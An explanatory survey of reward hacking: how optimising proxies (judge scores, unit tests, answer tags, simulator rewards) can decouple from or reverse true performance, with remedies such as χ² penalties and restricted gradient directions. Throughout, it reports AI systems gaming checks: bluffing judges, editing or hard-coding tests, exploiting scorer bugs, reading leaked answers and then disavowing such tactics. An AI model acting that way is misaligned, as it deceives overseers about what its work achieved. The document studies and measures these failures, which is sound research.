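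The loss depends on how people use the system. Someone who accepts every output loses nothing as long as correctness stays level, and someone with a full test suite mostly loses time. The people at risk are those who check briefly and trust the result, including developers who spot-check their own models. The effect sizes are also specific to this experiment, and Chandna and colleagues think they are probably inflated because a model that lacks the text it needs can raise its reward only by bluffing.

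### AI judges in place of people

Experiments published in 2026 replace the human evaluators with AI judges, which allows larger samples. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those judgments. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while its accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. A sample that size rules out a fall in accuracy of more than about 4 points, even if the two measurements are treated as independent. The model accepted 65 percent of its wrong answers before training and 91 percent afterwards.

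This is firmer evidence of decoupling than the human study provides, though 4 points would still be a fifth of the starting accuracy. It also comes from a model whose accuracy Zhou deliberately kept low by suppressing written reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy before training was between 76 and 88 percent, which left few wrong answers that could be accepted, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points.

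Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used one training recipe with judges of different strengths. The results are for a half-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps, on 200 problems held back from training.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
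| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The two weakest judges produced clear reversals. The plateau under the strongest judge is less certain, and Wang notes that small changes cannot be ruled out. It is also unclear whether the judge caused the plateau. When Wang rewarded this policy for correct answers instead, it gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so the training recipe may not have been able to improve it much. The evidence is clearer for a policy three times the size, which gained 5.4 points (1.3 to 9.6) when rewarded for correct answers. Under the strongest judge, its accuracy stayed at 61 percent while acceptance rose from 66 to 78 percent.

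*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, reports a different pattern. They trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary run, without debate, accuracy rose from a little below 67 percent to a peak of about 73 percent, then declined while the reward kept rising. That is a past-peak decline unless accuracy lost the whole gain of about 6 points. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the answer key, much as the human evaluators' did in the earlier study. Kenton and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked.

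## Traffic, epidemic and insulin controllers in simulation

A simulator can compute the true score at every step, without human judges or an answer key. Researchers can therefore train a controller on a flawed reward and measure how it performs on the reward they intended. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this in four environments: a road network with self-driving cars and simulated human drivers, an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained policies of different sizes on each, and scored every policy on both the proxy and the true reward. The largest policies had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

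### Nine proxies and five falls

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too little weight on harsh acceleration | no |
| Traffic | too little weight on lane changes | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no |
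| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting | no |
| Glucose | health risk in place of treatment cost | yes, gradually |

In the abrupt cases, policies above a certain size switched to a different strategy, which raised the proxy and sharply lowered the true reward. The drop was hard to predict from the trend among smaller policies.

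Proxies that included the right goals but weighted them badly did the least harm. Only one of the four led to a fall, compared with four of the other five proxies, although nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a rule. One of the proxies that did not lead to a fall rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger policies flew better and survived longer, so they earned more points by passing checkpoints.

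"No" in the table refers only to policy size. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement, the agent's true reward rose and then fell. A proxy that looks safe when researchers vary one kind of optimisation pressure can therefore fail when they vary another.

### The car that never merged

In one of the traffic simulations, human-like drivers fill a straight highway and cars controlled by the policy join from an on-ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy uses a seemingly similar measure, average speed. With smaller policies, the cars merge and slow the highway traffic a little, but with larger ones they stop on the ramp and stay there.

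An invented example shows why this raises the score. Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch and one more wants to join. If it merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds each. If it stops, the other 20 speed up to 30 metres per second, and the average speed of all 21 rises to 28.6. Those 20 cars save 133 seconds in total, so the average commute gets worse once the stopped car is more than 133 seconds late. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its commute time can grow without limit.

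The epidemic case is more debatable. The larger policy imposes restrictions before hospitals show signs of strain, which keeps intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes political cost, and restrictions without a visible reason may cause unrest. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger policy.

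All these falls are differences between larger and smaller policies trained on the same proxy. Without a baseline, the five cases are undetermined.

### A baseline for the simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues supplied a baseline for the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations. They also tested a chatbot and a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the gridworld, the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Higher true rewards are better throughout, and the figures after optimisation are medians of five training runs.

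| Task | Base policy | Its true reward | After optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | imitates a standard model of human driving | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Epidemic | imitates real and hand-written government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Glucose (thousands) | imitates a clinically tuned insulin controller | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chat | fine-tuned on example answers | 16.37 | 9.16 |
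| Gridworld | trained on the true reward, with 10 percent random moves | 5.86 | 2.35 |

All five are reversals, and each fall is more than twice the standard deviation between training runs. In the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks, the baseline is a base policy that stands in for existing practice. Training started from that policy, so the baseline is also the same system before optimisation.

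In the chat experiment, the true reward fell below baseline, an outcome that the experiments of Gao and colleagues left open. The proxy was a reward model with only 70 million parameters, and the true reward came from one with 8 billion.

The sizes of the falls are harder to interpret. The stopped car's delay keeps growing, so the traffic figure partly reflects how long the simulation ran. In the epidemic task, the true reward is the proxy plus a term for political cost, so if optimisation raised the proxy, that term must have fallen by more than the true reward did.

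Five reversals out of five are also not evidence of how often reversals happen in general. Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed. Laidlaw and colleagues chose traffic and epidemic proxies already known to cause trouble and tuned the training settings so that reward hacking would occur without a safeguard, which is reasonable for testing a safeguard. The experiments show that optimizing a plausible proxy can make a working controller perform far worse than it did at the start, but not that a typical proxy will do so.

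### One insulin simulator with the rewards swapped

The two papers give different accounts of the glucose task. In Pan and colleagues' text, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Their larger controllers reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Their summary table, however, gives the objective as minimising health risk, which the text treats as the proxy.

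In Laidlaw and colleagues' appendix, the roles are reversed, with the cost of insulin as the proxy and a standard measure of health risk as the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) follow the same set-up in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and their appendix confirms this, listing expected patient cost as the proxy and a blood-glucose risk measure as the true reward.

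The papers therefore describe two different experiments on one simulator. In Pan and colleagues' version, the patient is healthier but pays more. In the later version, treatment costs less but the patient's blood sugar goes far outside the healthy range. The drop from −72.6 to −599.0 reflects worse health, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result.

### Why the correlation fails

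Under the base policy, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the correlation depends only on the situations the base policy encounters, weighted by how often they occur. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so that situation hardly affects the correlation.

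As an invented example, suppose that a situation comes up once in 10,000 steps under the base policy, and that in it the proxy is 3 standard deviations above its average and the true reward is 20 below. This lowers the correlation by only 0.006 (3 × 20 / 10,000), too little to notice. But a policy that finds the situation and stays in it gains 3 standard deviations on the proxy and loses 20 on the true reward. Optimisation favours high proxy scores wherever they occur, including in situations where the base policy gave no evidence about the true reward.

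A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards after training does not rule out a fall in the true reward either. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards across 30 runs of each trained policy and usually found them still strongly correlated, even in cases where the true reward had fallen. The correlation measures whether runs that score higher on one reward also tend to score higher on the other, so it can stay high while the average true reward drops.

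The theory makes the risk precise. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation there. Let g be the gain in the average proxy after optimisation. Let χ² (chi-squared) be a measure of how far the policy has moved from the situations and actions the base policy usually produces. It is the average, over the new policy's steps, of how many times more often that policy reaches each situation and action than the base policy does, minus 1. Liu and colleagues prove that

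change in true reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The r·g term is the improvement that the correlation predicts. The other term is the most that the true reward could lose through whatever the proxy leaves out, and it grows as the policy moves into unfamiliar situations. The right-hand side is positive only if

g² > (1 − r²) · χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier bound has a different form but becomes positive under exactly the same condition. For a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, it guarantees an improvement only while χ² is below about 2 if r = 0.7, or about 5.3 if r = 0.9. In the invented example above, a policy that stays in the rare situation has a χ² of 9,999, which is far too high for the guarantee to hold. The bound also assumes that the policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does.

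### Staying where the base policy goes

The obvious remedy is to subtract from the proxy a penalty that grows with χ². Laidlaw and colleagues compared the usual penalty, which measures only how differently two policies would act in the same situation, with one based on the situations a policy reaches. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. An insulin controller that gives slightly too little every five minutes always stays close to the base policy's dose, but after some hours the patient's blood sugar reaches a level the base policy would never have allowed.

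| Task | Base policy | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on situations reached | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising the situations reached turned all four reversals into improvements on the base policy. It achieved about 85 percent of the gain from training directly on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 21 percent in the epidemic task. Penalising actions also prevented the collapse, but did no better than the base policy in the epidemic and glucose tasks.

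For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the comparison was between χ² and the usual KL divergence. KL grows much more slowly for very unusual behaviour, and is only 9.2 in the example of the rare situation. The best χ² penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81, both above the base policy's 16.37. But the KL runs were less reliable. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the worst of five KL runs won only 12 percent of comparisons with the starting model, while the worst χ² run won 52 percent.

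The penalty's strength decides which verdict a run gets. These are the glucose results for a KL penalty on situations and actions, with a baseline of −72.6:

| Penalty weight | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (thousands) | −48.9 | −61.9 | −101.2 | −181.6 | −497.9 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.015 to 0.006 loses some of the improvement but leaves the controller above its baseline, as in past-peak decline. Halving the penalty from there produces a reversal. The traffic controller has almost no intermediate range. With a χ² penalty of 0.00004 its true reward was −1.15, and with 0.00001 it was −54.35. At 0.00002, the median was −1.35 but the standard deviation across the five runs was 30, so at least one run must have collapsed.

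A stronger penalty isn't always safer. At a weight of 0.15, the glucose controller scored −106.6, well below the baseline that the penalty should have kept it near, possibly because the penalty relies on a second neural network's estimate of how far the policy has moved, which can be wrong.

Liu and colleagues object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer would not have. Their method trains the policy against the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. They choose r by the worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward, but they acknowledge that they have no principled way to set it. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. The worst-case scores leave out situations that the base policy never reached,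 where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so Liu and colleagues report the time spent there separately. They found that policies from the earlier method still reached such situations because its second network had too little training, and that training it longer greatly reduced the problem.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes another approach, which corrects the proxy using preferences between runs of the optimised policy and runs of a reference policy. Where the proxy reward is higher for the run that people reject, the method mainly lowers the reward for what happened in that run. On benchmarks drawn from Pan and colleagues' work, it matched or beat the alternatives with fewer preferences, though the preferences were simulated.

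### Language models that improved while the gap widened

Çağatan and Zhao, whose language models learned to step back and forth on the boat-race track, also trained models on Absent Supervisor, a gridworld where a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The visible reward penalizes crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward measures whether the agent behaves safely in either case.

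| Model | Visible reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| 14 billion parameters | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |

The 7-billion-parameter figures cover two of three training runs because the other stalled, and the larger model had not finished training. Çağatan and Zhao write that optimising the visible reward "fails to improve, and can degrade, hidden safety performance". Their starting scores do not support this for Absent Supervisor. The hidden reward rose by at least 66 points, so this is neither decoupling nor reversal, although the visible reward rose further and opened a gap of about 15 points.

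The starting point was very low, however. An agent loses a point per step and has at most 50 steps, so it would score −50 by wandering until time ran out. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to reach the goal at all. The models found the short path early and never learned to avoid it consistently. Rewarding individual steps more precisely did not help, and neither did a moderate bonus for varied behaviour. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the switch to the short path.

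## Three small optimisation runs that logged both scores

The gridworld models had almost no performance to lose when training began. Three single-author reports from 2026 cover systems that could already do part of their task, and each report compares a proxy with a separate measure of performance.

### A reward for answer tags

One researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer inside a pair of "answer" tags. The reward was 1 for using the tags and 0 for leaving them out, whether or not the answer was correct. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sampled eight answers to each problem and reinforced those that scored above their group's average.

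Every 20 steps, the researcher tested the model on 50 held-out problems and counted an answer as correct if its last number was right.

| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with tags | 0.438 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

Accuracy fell below the baseline set by the untrained model, so this is a reversal. The fall is more than three standard errors, even counting the eight answers to each problem as one. More than four fifths of it came in the first 20 steps, while the model was learning to use the tags. After that, nearly every answer in a group earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce and accuracy could not recover.

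The damage came from leaving correctness out of the reward, and rewarding tags does not have to cause it. When the researcher gave correctness a weight of 0.7 and tags a weight of 0.3, tag use rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. In a similar case, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that a design that gave 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers reached the highest training reward of three designs, 0.358, but the lowest peak share of exactly correct answers, 20.5 percent against 21.6 and 21.9. All three designs had begun below 5 percent, so rewarding format inflated the score without causing a fall below baseline.

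### One set of answers, three accuracies

The researcher warns that measured accuracy depends on the extractor, the program that picks the final answer out of the model's text. To test this, the researcher compared three simple extraction rules with Claude Haiku 4.5's readings of the final answers in 500 outputs. Claude's readings had matched the researcher's own on 48 of 50 outputs. By Claude's readings, 28 percent of the answers (140 of 500) were correct.

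| Rule | Answers counted as correct | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number anywhere in the text | 192 (38%) | 5 | 57 |
| Right number comes last | 133 (27%) | 12 | 5 |
| Right number inside the tags | 46 (9%) | 96 | 2 |

A change in writing style can therefore look like a change in ability. In another run, the researcher rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside tags. Accuracy scored this way rose from 10.0 to 27.0 percent, but the share of answers in tags also rose, from 41.7 to 89.0 percent. Among tagged answers, the share that were correct rose only from 24 to 30 percent, so about two thirds of the apparent gain came from using tags more often.

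The measured change in accuracy also depends on how the model generates its answers. After training with the last-number rule as the reward, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose from 0.265 to 0.325. When the model always chose its most probable next token, the number of correct answers, by Claude's readings, fell from 23 out of 50 to 16. That fall could easily be chance, but taken alone, the two measurements would lead to opposite conclusions about whether accuracy had improved.

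For the run that rewarded tags alone, the published results give accuracy only as measured by the last-number rule. If the rule made errors at the same rates as in the 500-answer test, actual accuracy fell from about 24 percent to about 1 percent. Errors by the rule could explain the whole fall only if the share of correct answers it recognised had dropped from nine in ten to one in ten. That could happen if training taught the model to write more numbers after the closing tag, but the model would have to do so almost every time it answered correctly.

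The fall would look smaller under the tag rule. The untrained model scores only about 10 percent by that rule because it often omits the tags. After training, every answer has them, and if the tagged number is also the last one, the score would be 2.5 percent. Under the loosest rule, the untrained model scores about 38 percent. The trained model could match that only if it mentioned the right number in more than a third of its answers while ending on it in only one in 40. The trained model therefore very probably scores below the untrained one whichever rule is used, but the gap could be anywhere from under 10 points to over 30.

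### A search agent paid for good habits

Including correctness in the reward does not guarantee that accuracy will hold up. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

reward = F1 + a·grounding − b·searches − c·repetition − d·malformed searches

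F1 measures how closely the answer's words match the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the passages the agent retrieved. The other terms penalise searching too much, repeating queries and issuing searches the software cannot parse.

Every term counts whether or not the answer is right. If a were 0.5 (a made-up weight), a wrong answer copied from a retrieved passage could score half as much as a correct answer with no support.

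At step 500, the agent matched the reference answer exactly on about 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. Grounding was about 88 percent. Verma's commentary describes an agent that learned to "search a lot", but the timeline shows it making about one search per question at that point. A single search fits the reward better because it keeps the search penalty low and makes repetition impossible. It would also hurt accuracy on questions that need facts from two different pages.

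At step 1,302 the agent's outputs reached the length limit and the training score collapsed. Verma suspected that cutting outputs short was the cause and doubled the limit, but the score collapsed again at step 1,416. The higher limit allowed longer outputs but did not change what was rewarded. The length limit also could not explain the loss of accuracy, which had begun hundreds of steps before the collapse.

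Verma concludes that the reward's shape was the root cause. The evidence that it caused the loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it caused the collapse. A run rewarded on F1 alone, without the other four terms, also collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Another run that kept the plain sum did not collapse, though its results were worse.

The fix was to multiply the four extra terms by F1·σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a completely wrong answer gets no reward for being grounded. It also gets no penalties, so it scores the same after ten searches as after one.

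The published timeline for the original run starts at step 500, so it omits the untrained model's accuracy, which is needed to tell whether the run was a reversal. If the untrained model matched fewer than 19.9 percent of reference answers, the run was a past-peak decline. That seems more likely, because exact match is hard for a model that has not learned to answer in a few words, and the agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* matched fewer than 5 percent when their logs began. But those agents may have started from weaker models or faced harder questions, so the case is undetermined.

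The fall from step 500 to step 1,000 is less certain than it looks, because the timeline omits the number of questions. Verma at first chose between versions using about 36 questions per dataset, and the published comparisons cover six datasets. If each score in the timeline came from 216 questions in all, the 95 percent interval on the 6.9-point fall would be about ±8 points, wide enough to include no change. With 500 questions per dataset, it would be about ±2 points. Verma also reports that two evaluations of a later version, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent. That unexplained gap is larger than the fall, so the scores at steps 500 and 1,000 are comparable only if Verma used the same questions, search index and extractor for both.

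### A prompt revised to suit its judge

Optimisation can also change a system's instructions instead of the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt of another, the agent, and keeps the versions that score best. Most of these systems review contracts for clauses that break a company's rules. Human reviewers had marked each clause as a violation or not, highlighted the relevant words and written down their reasons. An AI judge then compared the agent's reasons with the reviewers'.

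In one case the judge gave too much weight to certain stock terms, and the optimiser produced a prompt that made the agent start every explanation with a preamble full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision, the share of flagged defects that are real, "did not change at all". By this measure the case is decoupling, with the earlier prompt as the baseline.

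Wahi gives neither precision figures nor the number of cases for this incident. The two pass rates, 23.1 and 80.0 percent, probably come from different sets of cases, perhaps 3 passes out of 13 and then 12 out of 15. Up to 100 cases, only a set of 65 can produce both percentages, and none of Wahi's test suites had 65 cases. If the agent flagged about 15 clauses each time and 70 percent of the flags were right, the 95 percent interval on a change in precision would be about ±33 points.

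A large fall is unlikely, because a preamble changes how the agent explains a defect and gives it no obvious reason to flag different clauses. But precision does not count missed defects, so an agent could begin to overlook half of the violations and keep the same precision. The finding of decoupling therefore applies only to the defects the agent flagged.

In a separate incident, a program that converted the reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever it did not find a particular string, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It mislabelled one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the flag as a false alarm, and the optimiser then deleted the useful tax-compliance rules from the prompt.

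For missing tax clauses, this is a reversal from the earlier prompt, though Wahi reports no before-and-after score. Testing on held-out cases might not have caught it, because labels made by the same program could contain the same error. In a later paper, Wahi classes the wording case as exploitation and the label case as a loss of capability, and notes that the two cases don't give a controlled estimate of a full curve. The two failures are unrelated, so together they don't show a plateau followed by a fall.

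Wahi also found an extractor error that gave a broken judge a better score. An optimiser revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings in the expected format, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings on average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the placeholder prompt. People noticed only when they audited the result.

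### How much one run can establish

A single run can prove that an outcome is possible, but gives little idea of how often it happens. Verma estimates how many runs it takes to establish a difference between two training methods:

runs per method ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and Δ is the difference in accuracy. The constants correspond to 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With Verma's σ of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. Detecting a fall of 7 points, like the search agent's, would take about eight. Detecting a fall of 20 points, like the one under the format reward, would take one, provided that the smaller model's σ is also at most 5 points.

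Some failures affect only a few seeds. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twelve seeds with a default answer checker as the reward, then repeated the runs with a stricter checker. The two sets of models differed in accuracy by less than 1 point on average when scored by the default checker. When the strict checker scored them, two of the models trained with the default checker were 55 and 63 points less accurate than their counterparts, and the other ten differed from theirs by less than 8 points. Someone who trained only one model with the default checker would have had a five-in-six chance of missing the problem, even if they had scored it with the strict checker.

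Like the simulations, these cases cannot show how often failures happen, because Verma organised the book around runs that broke and Wahi set out to catalogue failures.

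## Coding agents that pass the tests

NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they used reinforcement learning more for work such as software development. This happened even though passing unit tests, a reward that is easy to check automatically, seems more objective than a reward model's score.

Suppose a program should say whether a given year is a leap year, and the tests check 2023, 2024 and 2025. All of these programs pass:

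- one that applies the full rule, including the exception for most century years;
- one that checks only whether the year divides by 4, and so gets 1900 wrong;
- one that stores the answers for the tested years and answers "no" for every other year.

All of them receive the same reward. Wang and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of different behaviours that an evaluator scores alike. The third program exploits the tests, but the second contains an ordinary mistake, so a pass rate can exceed the share of correct programs even if no agent cheats. The programs that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing the two easiest tests are an example.

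An agent that can open files and run commands has more ways to pass, such as altering the tests or the software that scores them, finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look, or skipping a required check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. The same models disavowed such strategies when METR's researchers asked about them, so misunderstanding the task does not explain this behaviour.

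### Tests that the agent cannot see

The usual true score for code is the share of programs that pass hidden tests, which the agent can't read or change. Hidden tests that added the years 1900 and 1996 would tell the three leap-year programs apart. But hidden tests still cover only a sample of cases, and their author may overlook the same cases as the author of the visible tests. They also don't measure much of what a maintainer considers before merging a change, such as whether other people can read and maintain the code.

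Hidden tests are less useful for catching cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the tested answers or edit the test files. It used human review to assess hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited files. An AI judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and hidden tests added little.

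Comparing a coding agent with its baseline requires a measure of whether its code works, which a hidden test provides and a judge that looks for cheating does not. A program can fail a hidden test because the agent cheated or because it made a mistake, and an agent that edits the test file may still have written a correct program.

A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so the measure already includes the baseline, and a true value below 1 means the new code is slower. In 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that used language models to write code for graphics processors, and one of its claimed speed-ups turned out to be a slowdown. Judged by actual running time, that program fell below the baseline set by the original code, but a single program is not enough to tell how the system performed on average.

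### Half the answers right, then none

A training run is much easier to classify if researchers record the true score alongside the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records both for mathematics problems, where a reward for verifiable answers plays the role that tests play for code. The training prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The true score was the model's success rate on an evaluation without the loophole.

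Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 24,379 problems and held back another 1,498. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy rose to about 0.9 within about 50 updates and levelled off. The table gives the true score at its peak and after one and two epochs (full passes through the training problems).

| Training method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
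|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large or unstable gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted to 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted to 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The table omits the starting model's score, but the final score was zero, so ordinary training ended in a reversal if the starting model could solve any of the problems. It almost certainly could, because reinforcement learning strengthens answers a model already gives some of the time, and the true score soon reached one half. The score after one epoch, 0.190, cannot be classified as a plateau or a reversal without the starting model's score.

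The run would have looked finished to someone watching only the proxy reward, which showed no sign of the later losses. If the published batch size counts answers, each update used 256 problems and an epoch took about 95 updates. In that case, the proxy was roughly level from halfway through the first epoch, while the true score lost its last 19 points during the second.

The remedy in the last three rows restricts how training can change the model's weights. Deng and colleagues first train briefly on clean, supervised examples. They subtract the starting weights from the new ones and use singular value decomposition to break the change into separate directions, ordered by size. They keep the K largest. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G (the change that would most quickly raise the reward) with

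G′ = UΛUᵀG,

where the columns of U are the K trusted directions and Λ weights each one by its share of the clean change. If K is 2 and one direction accounted for three times as much change as the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The method discards everything outside these directions.

The idea came from comparing a clean run with one that learned the exploit. Deng and colleagues measured how similar each run's main direction of change at update 20 was to its main direction at update 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction did not turn. The average was about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the run that learned the exploit, where some layers fell below 0.1. Two runs can show that the exploit and the turn occurred together, but not that the turn is a reliable sign of an exploit.

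The remedy kept the true score close to its peak for two epochs, but how long it lasts is less clear for the looser versions. The runs with 5 and 10 directions stayed free of the exploit until about update 200. By the count above, the second epoch ended at about update 190, so their last scores in the table may come from just before the exploit began. The run with a single direction did not reach the exploiting runs' high proxy scores within 400 updates, so the evidence of lasting protection is strongest for that run.

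### One cheating rate, two verdicts

Far more reports give the rate at which agents cheat than the number of tasks they really solve. A cheating rate can't replace the true score, because cheating lowers that score only on tasks the agent could have solved.

In the invented example below, every system attempts the same 100 tasks. All cheats and correct honest solutions pass the tests, while all honest mistakes fail.

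| System | Could solve honestly | Cheats on | Solvable tasks among those | Passes | Truly solves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | baseline |
| Trained model A | 45 | 30 | 5 | 70 | 40 | decoupling |
| Trained model B | 45 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 25 | reversal |
| Trained model C | 45 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 35 | reversal |

Models A and B have the same ability and the same cheating rate. Model A mostly cheats when it is stuck, so it still solves as many tasks as the system did before training. Model B often cheats on tasks it could have solved, and it ends 15 below the baseline. Model C cheats a third as often as A but solves fewer tasks, because each of its cheats replaces a real solution.

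If H is the number of tasks a model could solve honestly, c the number it cheats on and s the number of solvable tasks among those, then

tasks truly solved = H − s

tasks passed = H − s + c.

With H at 45 and c at 30, s could be anything from 0 to 30, so the true score could be anywhere from 15 to 45. The verdict changes once s exceeds 5, the improvement in ability that training produced.

The three trained models can all still solve 45 tasks, and would do so if someone closed the exploit and they went back to honest work. But Deng and colleagues' model solved nothing even without the exploit, so it had lost the ability to do the work or had at least stopped trying.

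The formulas also suggest a better statistic, total passes minus cheated passes, which counts every hacked run as a failure. It gives 40 for model A and 25 for model B, and we can calculate it without knowing what either model could have solved if it hadn't cheated. The audit must catch every cheat, and the tests must be strict enough that an honest pass means a correct solution.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of this kind for cybersecurity tasks, covering 22 frontier models, 23 tasks and three prompts, or 1,518 runs in all. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tests on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The other 15.4 points came from cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from files in the test infrastructure. The inflation varied by model, with some pass rates up to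 five times the honest rate.

This gap between proxy and true score is not enough to tell a plateau from a fall below baseline, because that requires comparing each model with an earlier version of itself. It also does not measure how many of the tasks the models passed by cheating they could have solved honestly. Without those cheats, their honest rate would be between 26.1 percent, if they could have solved none of those tasks, and 41.5 percent, if they could have solved all of them.

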